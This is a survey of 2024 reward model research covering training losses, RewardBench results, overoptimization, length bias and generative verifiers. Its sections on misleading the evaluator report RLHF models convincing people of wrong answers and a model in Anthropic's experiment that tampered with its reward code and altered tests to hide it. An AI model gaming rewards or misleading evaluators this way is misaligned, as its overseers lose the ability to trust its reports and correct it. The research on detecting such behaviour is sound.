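# Reward model research in 2024: benchmarks, generative rewards and verifiable rewards

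## How reward models were trained and ranked

A reward model is a neural network that scores a response to a prompt, giving better responses higher numbers. Developers need one because no formula can measure most of what makes an answer good. Nobody can write a program that measures whether an explanation of a tax rule is clear, but people can read two explanations and pick the clearer one. Developers train the reward model on a limited number of these choices so it can score answers that no person has read. They then train a language model to write answers that score higher. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), helped produce ChatGPT and Claude.

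For several years, researchers studied reward models much less than the chatbots trained with them. Few reward models were public, and there was no common way to test them until March 2024, when the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, released RewardBench, the first benchmark for reward models. Developers then competed for the top of its leaderboard. That year, researchers also built reward models that reason in writing, measured the damage done when training relies too heavily on a score, and partly moved to automatic checks.

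### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss

Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two responses, where a person or another language model has labelled the better response as chosen and the worse one as rejected. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), an open training recipe from the RLHFlow project, explains that comparisons are popular because people struggle to give accurate absolute scores and find it easier to choose between two options.

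To build the scorer, developers usually take a language model that already follows instructions and swap its last layer, which predicts the next word, for one that outputs a single number. They then need a rule that turns two scores into a prediction about which response a labeller would choose. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons:

P(chosen wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))

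Here r is the reward model's score. The training loss is −ln P(chosen wins), which is small when the model ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. If the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the difference is 1.5, so the formula gives the chosen answer an 82% chance of winning and the loss is 0.20. If the scores are swapped, the chance falls to 18% and the loss rises to 1.70. Training adjusts the network's weights over many thousands of pairs to lower the average loss.

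The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding 100 to every score for one prompt would not change the loss, so a score means little on its own. An answer that scores 4 on one prompt may be worse than an answer that scores 2 on another.

### From a score to a better model

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which needs no further training. A language model writes N responses to a prompt, and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest. This requires N times as much generation, so developers often train the language model itself.

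In RLHF the model under training is the policy. It writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (in 2024 most often proximal policy optimization, or PPO) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The quantity to maximise is

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy and π₀ is the model it started as. The KL divergence measures how far the two have drifted apart: it is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of π's probability divided by π₀'s. The constant β sets the price of drifting. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for paying it. The reward model is accurate only on text like the text it trained on, and without the penalty the policy may collapse into repeating a few high-scoring answers.

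Their own contribution was a way to skip the separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution: the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turn that equation around and the reward becomes a function of the policy:

r(x, y) = β ln [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β ln Z(x)

The rescaling factor Z(x) is a sum over every possible response and takes far too much computation to evaluate. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when Bradley-Terry takes the difference between their rewards. The resulting loss trains the policy directly on preference pairs. This method is called direct preference optimization (DPO), and its implicit reward is β ln [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]. If β is 0.1 and training has made the chosen answer eight times as probable as before and the rejected one half as probable,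 their implicit rewards are 0.21 and −0.07. Bradley-Terry then gives the chosen answer a 57% chance of being preferred.

Any chat model trained with DPO can also serve as a reward model, provided its starting model is available. RewardBench ranked such models alongside purpose-built reward models.

### What RewardBench measured

Before the benchmark, researchers mostly tested reward models on leftover data from earlier RLHF projects. Human annotators disagreed so often on those sets that accuracy topped out between 60% and 70%. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, therefore looked for pairs where the better answer was better for a reason someone could verify, such as a bug or a wrong fact in the other one. RewardBench has 2,985 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected answer, in four sections:

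- Chat (358 pairs) sets good answers to ordinary requests against clearly weaker ones.
- Chat Hard (456) holds close calls and traps, including polished answers to a slightly different question from the one in the prompt.
- Safety (740) covers dangerous requests, where the chosen answer is a refusal, and harmless requests with alarming words in them, where the chosen answer helps.
- Reasoning (1,431) pairs correct code with buggy code, often only a word or two apart, and correct mathematics with faulty solutions.

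A reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. Random guessing would give 50%.

Starling-RM-34B, one of the stronger early entries, ranked the better answer higher in 91% of the natural comparisons in Chat Hard but in only 31% of those where the rejected answer addressed a similar but different question, which is well below chance. The Safety results showed that training had left some models favouring compliance too often and others favouring refusal too often. UltraRM-13b ranked the refusal higher on just 18% of the dangerous requests, while Qwen1.5-14B-Chat did so on 93% but ranked the helpful answer higher on only 42% of the harmless requests with alarming words. DPO models were also uneven. The 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 scored 76.1 overall but only 52.8 on the older preference test sets.

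The original scoring counts those older sets as a fifth section, Prior Sets, at half weight. People cite two overall scores for ArmoRM, the top open model in the paper, depending on whether they include this section. ArmoRM scored 96.9 on Chat, 76.8 on Chat Hard, 92.2 on Safety and 97.3 on Reasoning, which sum to 363.2 and average 90.8. Adding its 74.3 on Prior Sets at half weight gives (363.2 + 37.15) / 4.5, or 89.0.

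The choice of formula affected the size of the lead. By 12 June 2024, about three months after the launch, a model from the chip company NVIDIA had scored 92.0 on the four sections, 1.2 points ahead of ArmoRM. Under the original formula, which also counts Prior Sets, its lead shrinks to 0.3 points because it scored only 67.4 on that section.

Lambert and colleagues noted that nobody had yet linked RewardBench scores to usefulness in RLHF. By October, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had reported a negative correlation between the two among the top models.

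### Three recipes for the top of the leaderboard

NVIDIA bought careful human labels to train its reward models. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected 10,681 prompts with two responses each. About 1,000 annotators rated the responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each response, and two more rated it if the first three disagreed badly. The team and its contractor eventually threw out about half of all the ratings. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect.

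NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a large reward model trained by regression instead of Bradley-Terry. Its final layer outputs five numbers, and training minimises the squared error between these and human ratings. The model then combines the five outputs in a weighted sum. One output is for verbosity. Longer answers tend to be better on average, so a model trained only on preferences may mistake length for quality, and the separate output is meant to keep the two apart. NVIDIA also used the model to filter and rank synthetic training data, which made up over 98% of the data for aligning the accompanying chat model.

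Some of the 92.0 came from model size, but a comparison at a fixed size suggests that most of it came from the labels. A Llama 3 70B model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8. The same base model scored 79.1 when trained on the Open Assistant dataset, 73.9 on Anthropic's much larger HH-RLHF, and 66.1 on the first HelpSteer, which had only one annotator per response.

RLHFlow built ArmoRM to get more out of existing labels. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) pointed out that many preference datasets begin as ratings, which their makers then convert into pairs, so a pair rated 1 and 5 looks the same as a pair rated 2 and 3. To use the original ratings, they froze the Llama-3 8B Bradley-Terry model from *RLHF Workflow* and fitted a linear layer that predicts 19 attributes from eight datasets.

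To combine the nineteen scores into one that can rank responses, the team added a gating network, a small network that reads only the prompt and outputs nineteen non-negative weights that sum to one. The network can then put most of the weight on safety for a dangerous request, and on attributes tied to helpfulness for a mathematics question. Because most attributes correlated with length, before combining the scores the team subtracted from each one a multiple of the verbosity score, just large enough to bring the correlation to zero on a reference dataset. The team trained the gating network on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

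Training the linear layer needed only a CPU and the gating network a single GPU, yet the full score rose from the parent model's 83.6 to 89.0. Training the extra layers also added rating data, so the gain can't all be attributed to the gating network.

Skywork AI, part of the Chinese company Kunlun, relied on heavy data filtering. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) started with 378,000 public pairs and kept about 80,000. About 93% of the original pairs came from Magpie, a family of synthetic datasets in which Llama models wrote both the prompts and the responses, and ArmoRM's scores determined which response counted as chosen. The team also used ArmoRM scores to rank the Magpie pairs, keeping the top 30% in mathematics and in code and the top 10% of everything else. The training data also included HelpSteer2, so the new leading model drew on work behind both of its rivals.

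Cutting Skywork's dataset from 378,000 pairs to 80,000 raised scores. Gemma-2-27B scored 92.6 when trained on the full set and 93.8 when trained on the smaller one, compared with 88.1 when trained on RLHFlow's 700,000 pairs. An 8B Llama model's scores followed the same order.

Skywork used the plain Bradley-Terry loss after trying seven variants, none of which scored higher. Most were meant to widen the gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses. The two closest variants, at 93.7 and 93.6, effectively tied with the plain loss, since a single Chat pair changes the overall score by 0.07 points. Cross-entropy, which pushes each response's score up or down separately instead of comparing the two, did worst by a clear margin, at 87.6.

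NVIDIA soon showed that the loss can matter when the labels carry more information. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) added a second set of labels to the HelpSteer2 responses, recording which response was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. Plain Bradley-Terry scored 91.5 on this data. Multiplying each pair's loss by the strength of the preference (1, 2 or 3) raised that to 92.7, about level with the 93.0 of a model that predicted helpfulness ratings alone. Training on the ratings first and then on the weighted pairs scored 93.7. Extrapolating the model's weights further in the direction training had moved them produced Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which scored 94.1, the top score on 1 October 2024.

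| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Mean of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow's Llama-3 8B, Bradley-Terry | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 84.7 |
| ArmoRM (8B) | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 90.8 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 95.8 | 87.1 | 91.5 | 93.7 | 92.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 | 93.8 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 97.5 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 | 94.1 |

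Chat Hard accounts for more of the rise in scores than any other section, but its labels are the least reliable. GPT-4 labelled three of its six subsets, and people labelled the other three. The NVIDIA team found that its 70B model scored within 2.2 points of Skywork's on the human-labelled subsets but trailed by 11 to 19 points on the GPT-4 ones. Skywork's training data included OffsetBias, a dataset that contains GPT-4's judgments, so part of its lead may come from predicting those judgments better.

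### Contamination and the doubt about high scores

While Liu and colleagues were writing up their results, the RewardBench team warned them that about 5,000 prompts in Skywork's training data might overlap with the benchmark. The prompts came from a part of Magpie generated by Llama 3.1 405B, and the RewardBench team suspected that the model had trained on the benchmark's prompts and was reproducing them. The same detection script also flagged 15,349 prompts in RLHFlow's 700,000 pairs, which were used to train several other models on the leaderboard.

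When Liu and colleagues deleted the flagged Magpie pairs and retrained, the 27B model's RewardBench score rose from 93.8 to 94.3 and the 8B model's from 92.5 to 93.1, although removing contamination usually lowers scores. Deleting the remaining matches changed almost nothing. They guess that many of the deleted pairs expressed preferences that conflicted with RewardBench's. The overlap was also in the prompts, and seeing a prompt in advance helps little when the test is to rank two particular answers to it. The retraining also used a validation set to decide when to stop, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the deletions, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that leaked prompts had put Skywork on top.

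Overfitting in a looser sense is harder to rule out. Even if no test data leaks into training, developers who keep choosing data by its results on one public test will drift towards whatever scores well on it. After the release, the team filtered its data again and reached 96.3, then 96.8 after adding back some discarded pairs. It did not release these models, and wrote that it was unclear whether such scores reflected overfitting or a better training signal.

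A year later, the same group's *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared 31 open reward models on RewardBench and newer benchmarks. It found that models scoring above 90 on RewardBench did not reliably do better on the other benchmarks than models scoring about 80. Of the top 20 models, 16 shared a base model or were trained on very similar data. The paper described progress in open reward models since September 2024 as stagnant.

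To fix this, they gathered 40 million public pairs and kept 26 million after heavy curation. In the first stage, people verified a small set of pairs, and language models labelled a larger set using similar human-verified examples as a guide. In each round, the team looked for pairs like those the current reward model got wrong. In the second stage, they filtered the remaining tens of millions automatically, largely by checking whether the original label agreed with reward models from the first stage.

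The ablations support using human annotators. Adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs did not improve the starting model. Annotation raised the average benchmark score by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, compared with 3.2 points when they had written guidelines, search engines and other tools. Training used an unmodified Bradley-Terry loss.

The best 8B model trained on the 26 million pairs scored 96.4 on RewardBench, only 2.1 points above the retrained 27B model from 2024. The gap was wider across seven benchmarks, where the 8B model averaged 85.8 and the 27B model averaged 71.2. One of the seven was *RewardBench 2* (2025), Ai2's successor to RewardBench, on which the 8B model scored 84.1 and the 27B model scored 75.3, down from 94.3 on the original. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), RewardBench 2 has 1,865 cases, and most of them set one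 chosen answer against three rejected ones, so guessing scores 25% on those cases instead of the 50% expected with pairs.

Researchers still study the 2024 models. *reward-lens* (2026) traces how the score gap between two responses builds up through the layers of Skywork's 8B model and of ArmoRM. In Skywork's model, the gap reaches half its final size only about 90% of the way through the network. In ArmoRM, it does so earlier, at a depth that varies much more between response pairs, which the paper explains by the model's many attributes and its gating network.

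## Training against a reward model and what goes wrong

RewardBench measures how well a reward model ranks finished answers, but developers care about the quality of the language model trained against it. In 2024, the first direct tests of the link between RewardBench scores and that quality gave discouraging results.

### Leaderboard rank and trained models

A team at UC Berkeley ran the same training recipe nine times, changing only the reward model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* describes the experiment, which was part of a new benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored all of them. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response became the chosen answer and a random one became the rejected answer. The team then used DPO to train a separate copy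 of the Llama model on each reward model's pairs. They put the trained models and the original on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Visitors cast 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024.

| Reward model used in training | Arena score | Change from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | +38 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | +31 |
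| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | +26 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | +22 |
| ArmoRM | 1189 | +11 |
| None (the original model) | 1178 | 0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | −2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | −5 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | −5 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | −6 |

On this scale, a 38-point lead means winning about 55% of votes, so even the best reward model brought only a modest improvement. Four of the nine trained models scored slightly below the model they started from. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so there is no clear evidence that training harmed or helped these four. They include the models trained with Skywork's 27B and NVIDIA's 340B reward models, both of which had led RewardBench. The model trained with ArmoRM, which both had overtaken on RewardBench, scored higher.

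The experiment covered one base model and one training method, DPO. DPO trains on a fixed set of responses, while PPO keeps generating new ones, which gives the policy more chances to exploit a reward model's mistakes. The team also picked all nine reward models from near the top of RewardBench, and a correlation among models with such similar scores can easily turn negative. Four of the paper's authors had helped build Athene, whose reward models took the first two places, although voters could not see which model had written which answer.

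A reward model's accuracy on 16,038 earlier votes from the same website best predicted the final score. Accuracy in the model's weaker categories was a better predictor than its average accuracy, with a correlation of up to 0.80. The paper suggests this is because a policy can exploit any kind of prompt that the reward model judges badly. The correlation may also be partly due to visitors to the same site supplying both sets of votes.

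A year later, *RewardBench 2* found that how useful a benchmark score is depends on how developers use the reward model. To test best-of-N, the Ai2 team had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to questions from seven standard tests. The models' benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with how well their chosen responses did.

The PPO results were different. The team used 17 reward models to train an 8B Tülu 3 model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training. The weakest reward models gave poor results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark all brought the policy to about the same level, close to the 60.3 that DPO had reached. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different lineages. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct was a poor match for a Tülu policy, even though both descend from the same Llama base model.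 Results also suffered when the prompts used to train the reward model didn't match those used in PPO. The team therefore advises developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the reward model itself.

Shared lineage doesn't explain the PPE ranking, though. Skywork's 8B reward model is based on Llama 3.1, like the policy, and led to a score of 1176, while InternLM2-7B comes from an unrelated family and led to a higher score of 1204.

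### Style and length

Reward models can also rank well on a leaderboard while rewarding an answer's style more than its content. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence answer saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66.

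To measure this bias, the team collected 1,327 prompts, each with a right and a wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote nearly all the right and wrong answers, so a reward model could not pick the right one just by preferring the stronger model's writing. Each answer came in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and other formatting. The team compared every style of right answer with every style of wrong answer.

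The top-ranked model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, picked the right answer 89.0% of the time when that answer had the more favoured style and 74.7% when the styles matched. When the wrong answer had the more favoured style, accuracy fell to 46.6% overall, slightly worse than guessing, and to 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. A policy trained against such a scorer can increase its reward more by adding detail and formatting than by fixing a mistake. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct showed the opposite bias, scoring 69.4% when the wrong answer was more elaborate and 57.5% when the right answer was.

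The correctness scores from NVIDIA's 340B model clearly separated right from wrong answers only on safety prompts. In mathematics and code, the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily, even though the model scores correctness separately from verbosity.

*ODIN* (2024), from NVIDIA and the University of Maryland, tried to remove length from the reward itself. Its reward model has two output layers, one for quality and one for length. The Bradley-Terry loss applies to the sum of their scores. A second loss term strengthens the length score's correlation with the number of tokens and weakens the quality score's, and a third keeps the two layers' weights at right angles. Developers then discard the length output and train the policy on the quality score alone.

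ODIN reduced the correlation between reward and length to about −0.03, while accuracy on held-out preference pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Eight college students preferred policies trained with ODIN to ones trained on an ordinary reward model plus an explicit length penalty, at each of three matched lengths.

Some of the length bias remained, however. ODIN ranked 82.4% of pairs correctly when the chosen answer was longer, but only 45.4% when the rejected answer was longer, up from 39.3%. People had chosen the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs, which implies that ODIN picked the longer answer about 73% of the time, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model. This may be because ODIN's penalty measures correlation across a batch of different prompts, whereas a ranking compares two answers to the same prompt.

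### How far to push

Flaws in a reward model matter more as training pushes the score higher. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. When they optimized a policy against each proxy, the gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score kept climbing.

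Two formulas fit the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain is

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. A larger α means a faster initial gain, and a larger β means an earlier decline.

The gain peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-N, the slope is α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). It falls back to zero at d = α/β, twice as far out. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β ln d, so the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. It falls back to zero at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far out.

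The KL divergence of best-of-N is ln N − (N − 1)/N, so it grows very slowly with the number of samples. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt, and falls back to its starting value at d = 5, which takes about 200 billion. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. Without a penalty, d grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

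Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-N formula on data up to N = 1,000, and it predicted the results well up to N = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their peaks came later and were higher. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the training but peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

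The KL penalty, the usual safeguard, had the same effect as stopping training earlier and did not improve the gold score at any given distance, though the team warned that the result might depend on their settings. A more promising option is to collect new labels and retrain the reward model as the policy changes. If α and β stay constant, splitting the same distance into k rounds of retraining should add βd ln k to the final gain.

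The experiment measures the gap between one neural network and another, so it leaves out the errors people make when they judge answers.

### Ensembles and averaged weights

If one reward model has exploitable mistakes, several may not all share them. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest score, and taking the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which penalises disagreement.

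Suppose four of five reward models score one answer 3 and the fifth wrongly scores it 8, while all five score another answer 3.5. Taking the mean ranks the first answer higher, 4 to 3.5. Taking the lowest score ranks the second higher, 3.5 to 3. The variance penalty with a multiplier of 0.5 also ranks the second higher, 3.5 to 2.

The experiment used the same kind of gold model as OpenAI's, but the team also flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. With best-of-N, the two cautious methods showed no overoptimization at up to 12,500 samples, while taking the mean led to overoptimization on the noisy labels. Final gold scores were about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. With PPO, the cautious methods reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it. A single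 reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably.

These experiments used small models, with a policy of 1.4B parameters and reward models of at most 1.3B. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because their members often make the same errors.

Running five reward models also takes five times the memory and computation. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by averaging the models' weights into a single reward model. This works for models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model because their weights stay close enough together, whereas averaging two unrelated networks would normally produce nonsense. The Google DeepMind team varied the learning rate, the dropout, the order of the data and the checkpoint each run started from, so that the runs would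 make different mistakes.

Weight averaging also helps with wrong labels. Each run memorises mislabelled pairs differently, and averaging the weights tends to cancel out these errors while keeping what the runs share. An ensemble that averages scores keeps the memorised errors. On a summarisation task, a policy trained with WARM won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model, according to an automatic judge. Averaging more models delayed the collapse in quality but did not rule it out.

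### PPO or DPO

By 2024 many open projects had adopted DPO because it was simpler than PPO and took less compute. Two studies argued that this choice reduced quality. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued that DPO can favour answers unlike any in its training data. They also showed that PPO works much better with large batches and a few other adjustments. Their 34B model, trained with PPO, solved 22.4% of a set of competitive programming problems, compared with 16.4% for DeepMind's 41B AlphaCode. The reward came from running the code, so the result supports PPO as an algorithm but provides little evidence about learned reward models.

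*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang et al., 2024) varied one component of preference training at a time. PPO beat DPO by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general tasks, while better preference data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%. A developer choosing between a new algorithm and better data should therefore start with the data. In the later *RewardBench 2*, the best PPO run also beat the comparable DPO model, but most good runs only matched it.

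The best evidence for DPO's implicit reward comes from *RM-Bench*, which compared it with ordinary reward models trained on the same data:

| Training data | Ordinary reward model | Implicit reward | Implicit reward without the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 60.1 | 62.1 | 54.4 |
| StackExchange | 56.9 | 59.9 | 53.6 |
| Nectar | 54.1 | 58.8 | 44.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 52.2 | 57.5 | 47.8 |

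The implicit reward did better on all four datasets, and most of its advantage depends on dividing by the starting model's probabilities. But the comparison measures how well DPO models score other models' answers, which may be only weakly related to how well they write their own. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found almost no relationship between the two among models of the same size.

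"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms" mainly found that DPO overoptimizes too. The researchers trained models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods at seven strengths of the KL constraint, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. Quality rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting point. With a loose constraint, the 6.9B models were often at their best after training on only a quarter of the data. OpenAI's formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning fit the results well, although DPO involves no reinforcement learning. Quality still declined after correcting for length.

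For example, suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, which the starting model considers equally likely. One labeller prefers A to B and another prefers B to A. The DPO loss is lowest when A and B are equally likely. A policy can minimise it by giving each of them 50%, or by giving each a tiny probability and putting almost everything on C, which nobody has rated. Real datasets cover a very small share of possible answers, so the loss permits many policies that drift towards unrated ones.

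Several developers added a term to the loss to make the chosen answers more likely. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested Cohere's 7B and 35B models and found that higher likelihood of the chosen answers did not reliably improve results and sometimes made them worse. Higher likelihood was associated with better recall of facts but less varied output. The study used a reward model as the judge, so its results are subject to the weaknesses described above.

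### Misleading the evaluator

A reward model that predicted human choices perfectly would still inherit people's mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes those mistakes more common. They had people judge whether a model's answers to programming problems and questions about long passages were correct, with a time limit of three to ten minutes, and compared these judgments with known solutions.

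After RLHF, the models convinced people more often but solved no more of the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading task and 18.3 on the programming task. The researchers called this "U-Sophistry" (unintended sophistry), since nobody had trained the models to deceive. Evaluators with more time or better tools might have caught more errors, and some researchers have since tried giving evaluators AI critics. But commercial labellers often judge in a hurry, and a reward model trained on such labels would learn to reward convincing mistakes.

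A more serious worry is that a model that learns to game one reward will game others too. In Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (June 2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues tested this by training a language model on a series of tasks whose rewards it could game. The early tasks rewarded agreeing with a user's political views, and a later one rewarded altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. The final task, which the model never trained on, gave it access to the code that computed its reward.

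The model tampered with that code in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. In seven of the 45, it also altered tests in a way that hid the change. A comparison model without the earlier training never tampered in 100,000 trials. Training the model not to flatter users reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it.

The researchers designed the tasks to be easy to game and to reward gaming, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a model would tamper after ordinary training. The comparison does show that gaming can spread from simple tasks to a more serious one that the model was never trained on.

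## Reward models that write out their judgments

An ordinary reward model reads an answer once and outputs a number, so any reasoning about the answer has to happen in that single pass through the network. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from grade-school mathematics. Tim saves $34 a month by replacing a $60 cable package with Netflix for $10, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each before a 20% discount for buying both. One model-written solution priced Hulu and Disney Plus at $8 together instead of $16, and so got a saving of $42. An ordinary reward model scored this solution 0.999 out of 1, while a model that first wrote out a check of each step caught the mistake and scored it 0.0015.

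A generative reward model gives its judgment as text, while a scalar reward model outputs only a number. The simplest generative approach is LLM-as-a-judge, prompting an existing chat model to grade or compare answers. Ankner, Paul and colleagues noted in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (August 2024) that these judges, which had not been trained for the task, generally did worse than scalar models on RewardBench. Much of the year's work therefore went into training models to judge.

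Writing out judgments takes a lot of compute. A scalar model needs one forward pass per answer, while a judge that writes 300 words generates them one token at a time, and reinforcement learning requires a judgment for every answer the policy produces. Judges that compare answers use even more compute, since comparing every pair among 16 answers takes 120 judgments, or 240 if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

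### Turning "Yes" into a score

GenRM, a method from Zhang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, gives a language model a problem, a proposed solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The score is the probability that the model assigns to "Yes". The researchers trained the model with ordinary next-word prediction on solutions already marked right or wrong. They also trained it to write correct solutions, which made its verdicts more accurate, although too much of this training made them worse.

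In this basic form GenRM did about as well as an ordinary scalar model, or slightly better. The larger gains came from GenRM-CoT (for "chain of thought"), which writes a step-by-step check before answering. A single check can contain errors of its own, so the system samples K of them, usually 32, and averages the results:

score = (1/K) × [P₁(Yes) + P₂(Yes) + … + P_K(Yes)]

If three checks give "Yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the solution scores 0.6.

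For mathematics, Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the checks used to train GenRM. Filtering out checks that reached the wrong verdict still left some bad ones, because guessing gets a yes-or-no question right half the time. The team therefore gave Gemini a second solution with the correct final answer to compare against. Once trained, GenRM does not need this second solution.

With best-of-N, GenRM-CoT raised the share of grade-school problems solved from 73% to 93.4%, and the share of competition problems from 28% to 44.6%. On two word-manipulation tasks the average rose from 5% to 45.3%. But these figures start from a single unranked answer, so they include the gain that any decent reward model would bring. Results on four sets of mathematics questions separate the two, with reward models trained only on grade-school problems:

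| Questions | One answer, no ranking | Scalar reward model | GenRM-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| College mathematics | 47.6 | 53.0 | 56.1 |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9 | 50.0 | 53.5 |

Most of the improvement comes from ranking alone. Written checks add another 0.5 to 3.5 points, with larger gains on questions that are less like the training data.

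GenRM-CoT matched the scalar model's best-of-32 result on competition problems with 6.4 times fewer solutions, or five instead of 32. But at 32 checks per solution, it writes 160 checks, while the scalar model computes 32 quick scores. Using fewer checks may keep some of the benefit, since even one check per solution beat the scalar model on college mathematics.

### Learning from one's own critiques

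Ankner and colleagues, most of them at Databricks, built CLoud, a reward model that still outputs a numerical score but writes a critique of the answer first. An added output layer then produces the score from the prompt, the answer and the critique. They first trained a Llama 3 model to imitate critiques written by the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. That model then wrote its own critiques of the same answers, and they trained the scoring layer on these instead of the 405B model's critiques, using the Bradley-Terry loss.

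CLoud beat scalar models trained on the same preference pairs by 4.65 points on RewardBench at 8B parameters and by 5.84 at 70B. When the models chose the best of 16 answers, CLoud raised the win rate by only 1.84 points at 8B and 0.89 at 70B. Llama 405B labelled the training pairs and also judged these answers, so part of even that gain may reflect its biases.

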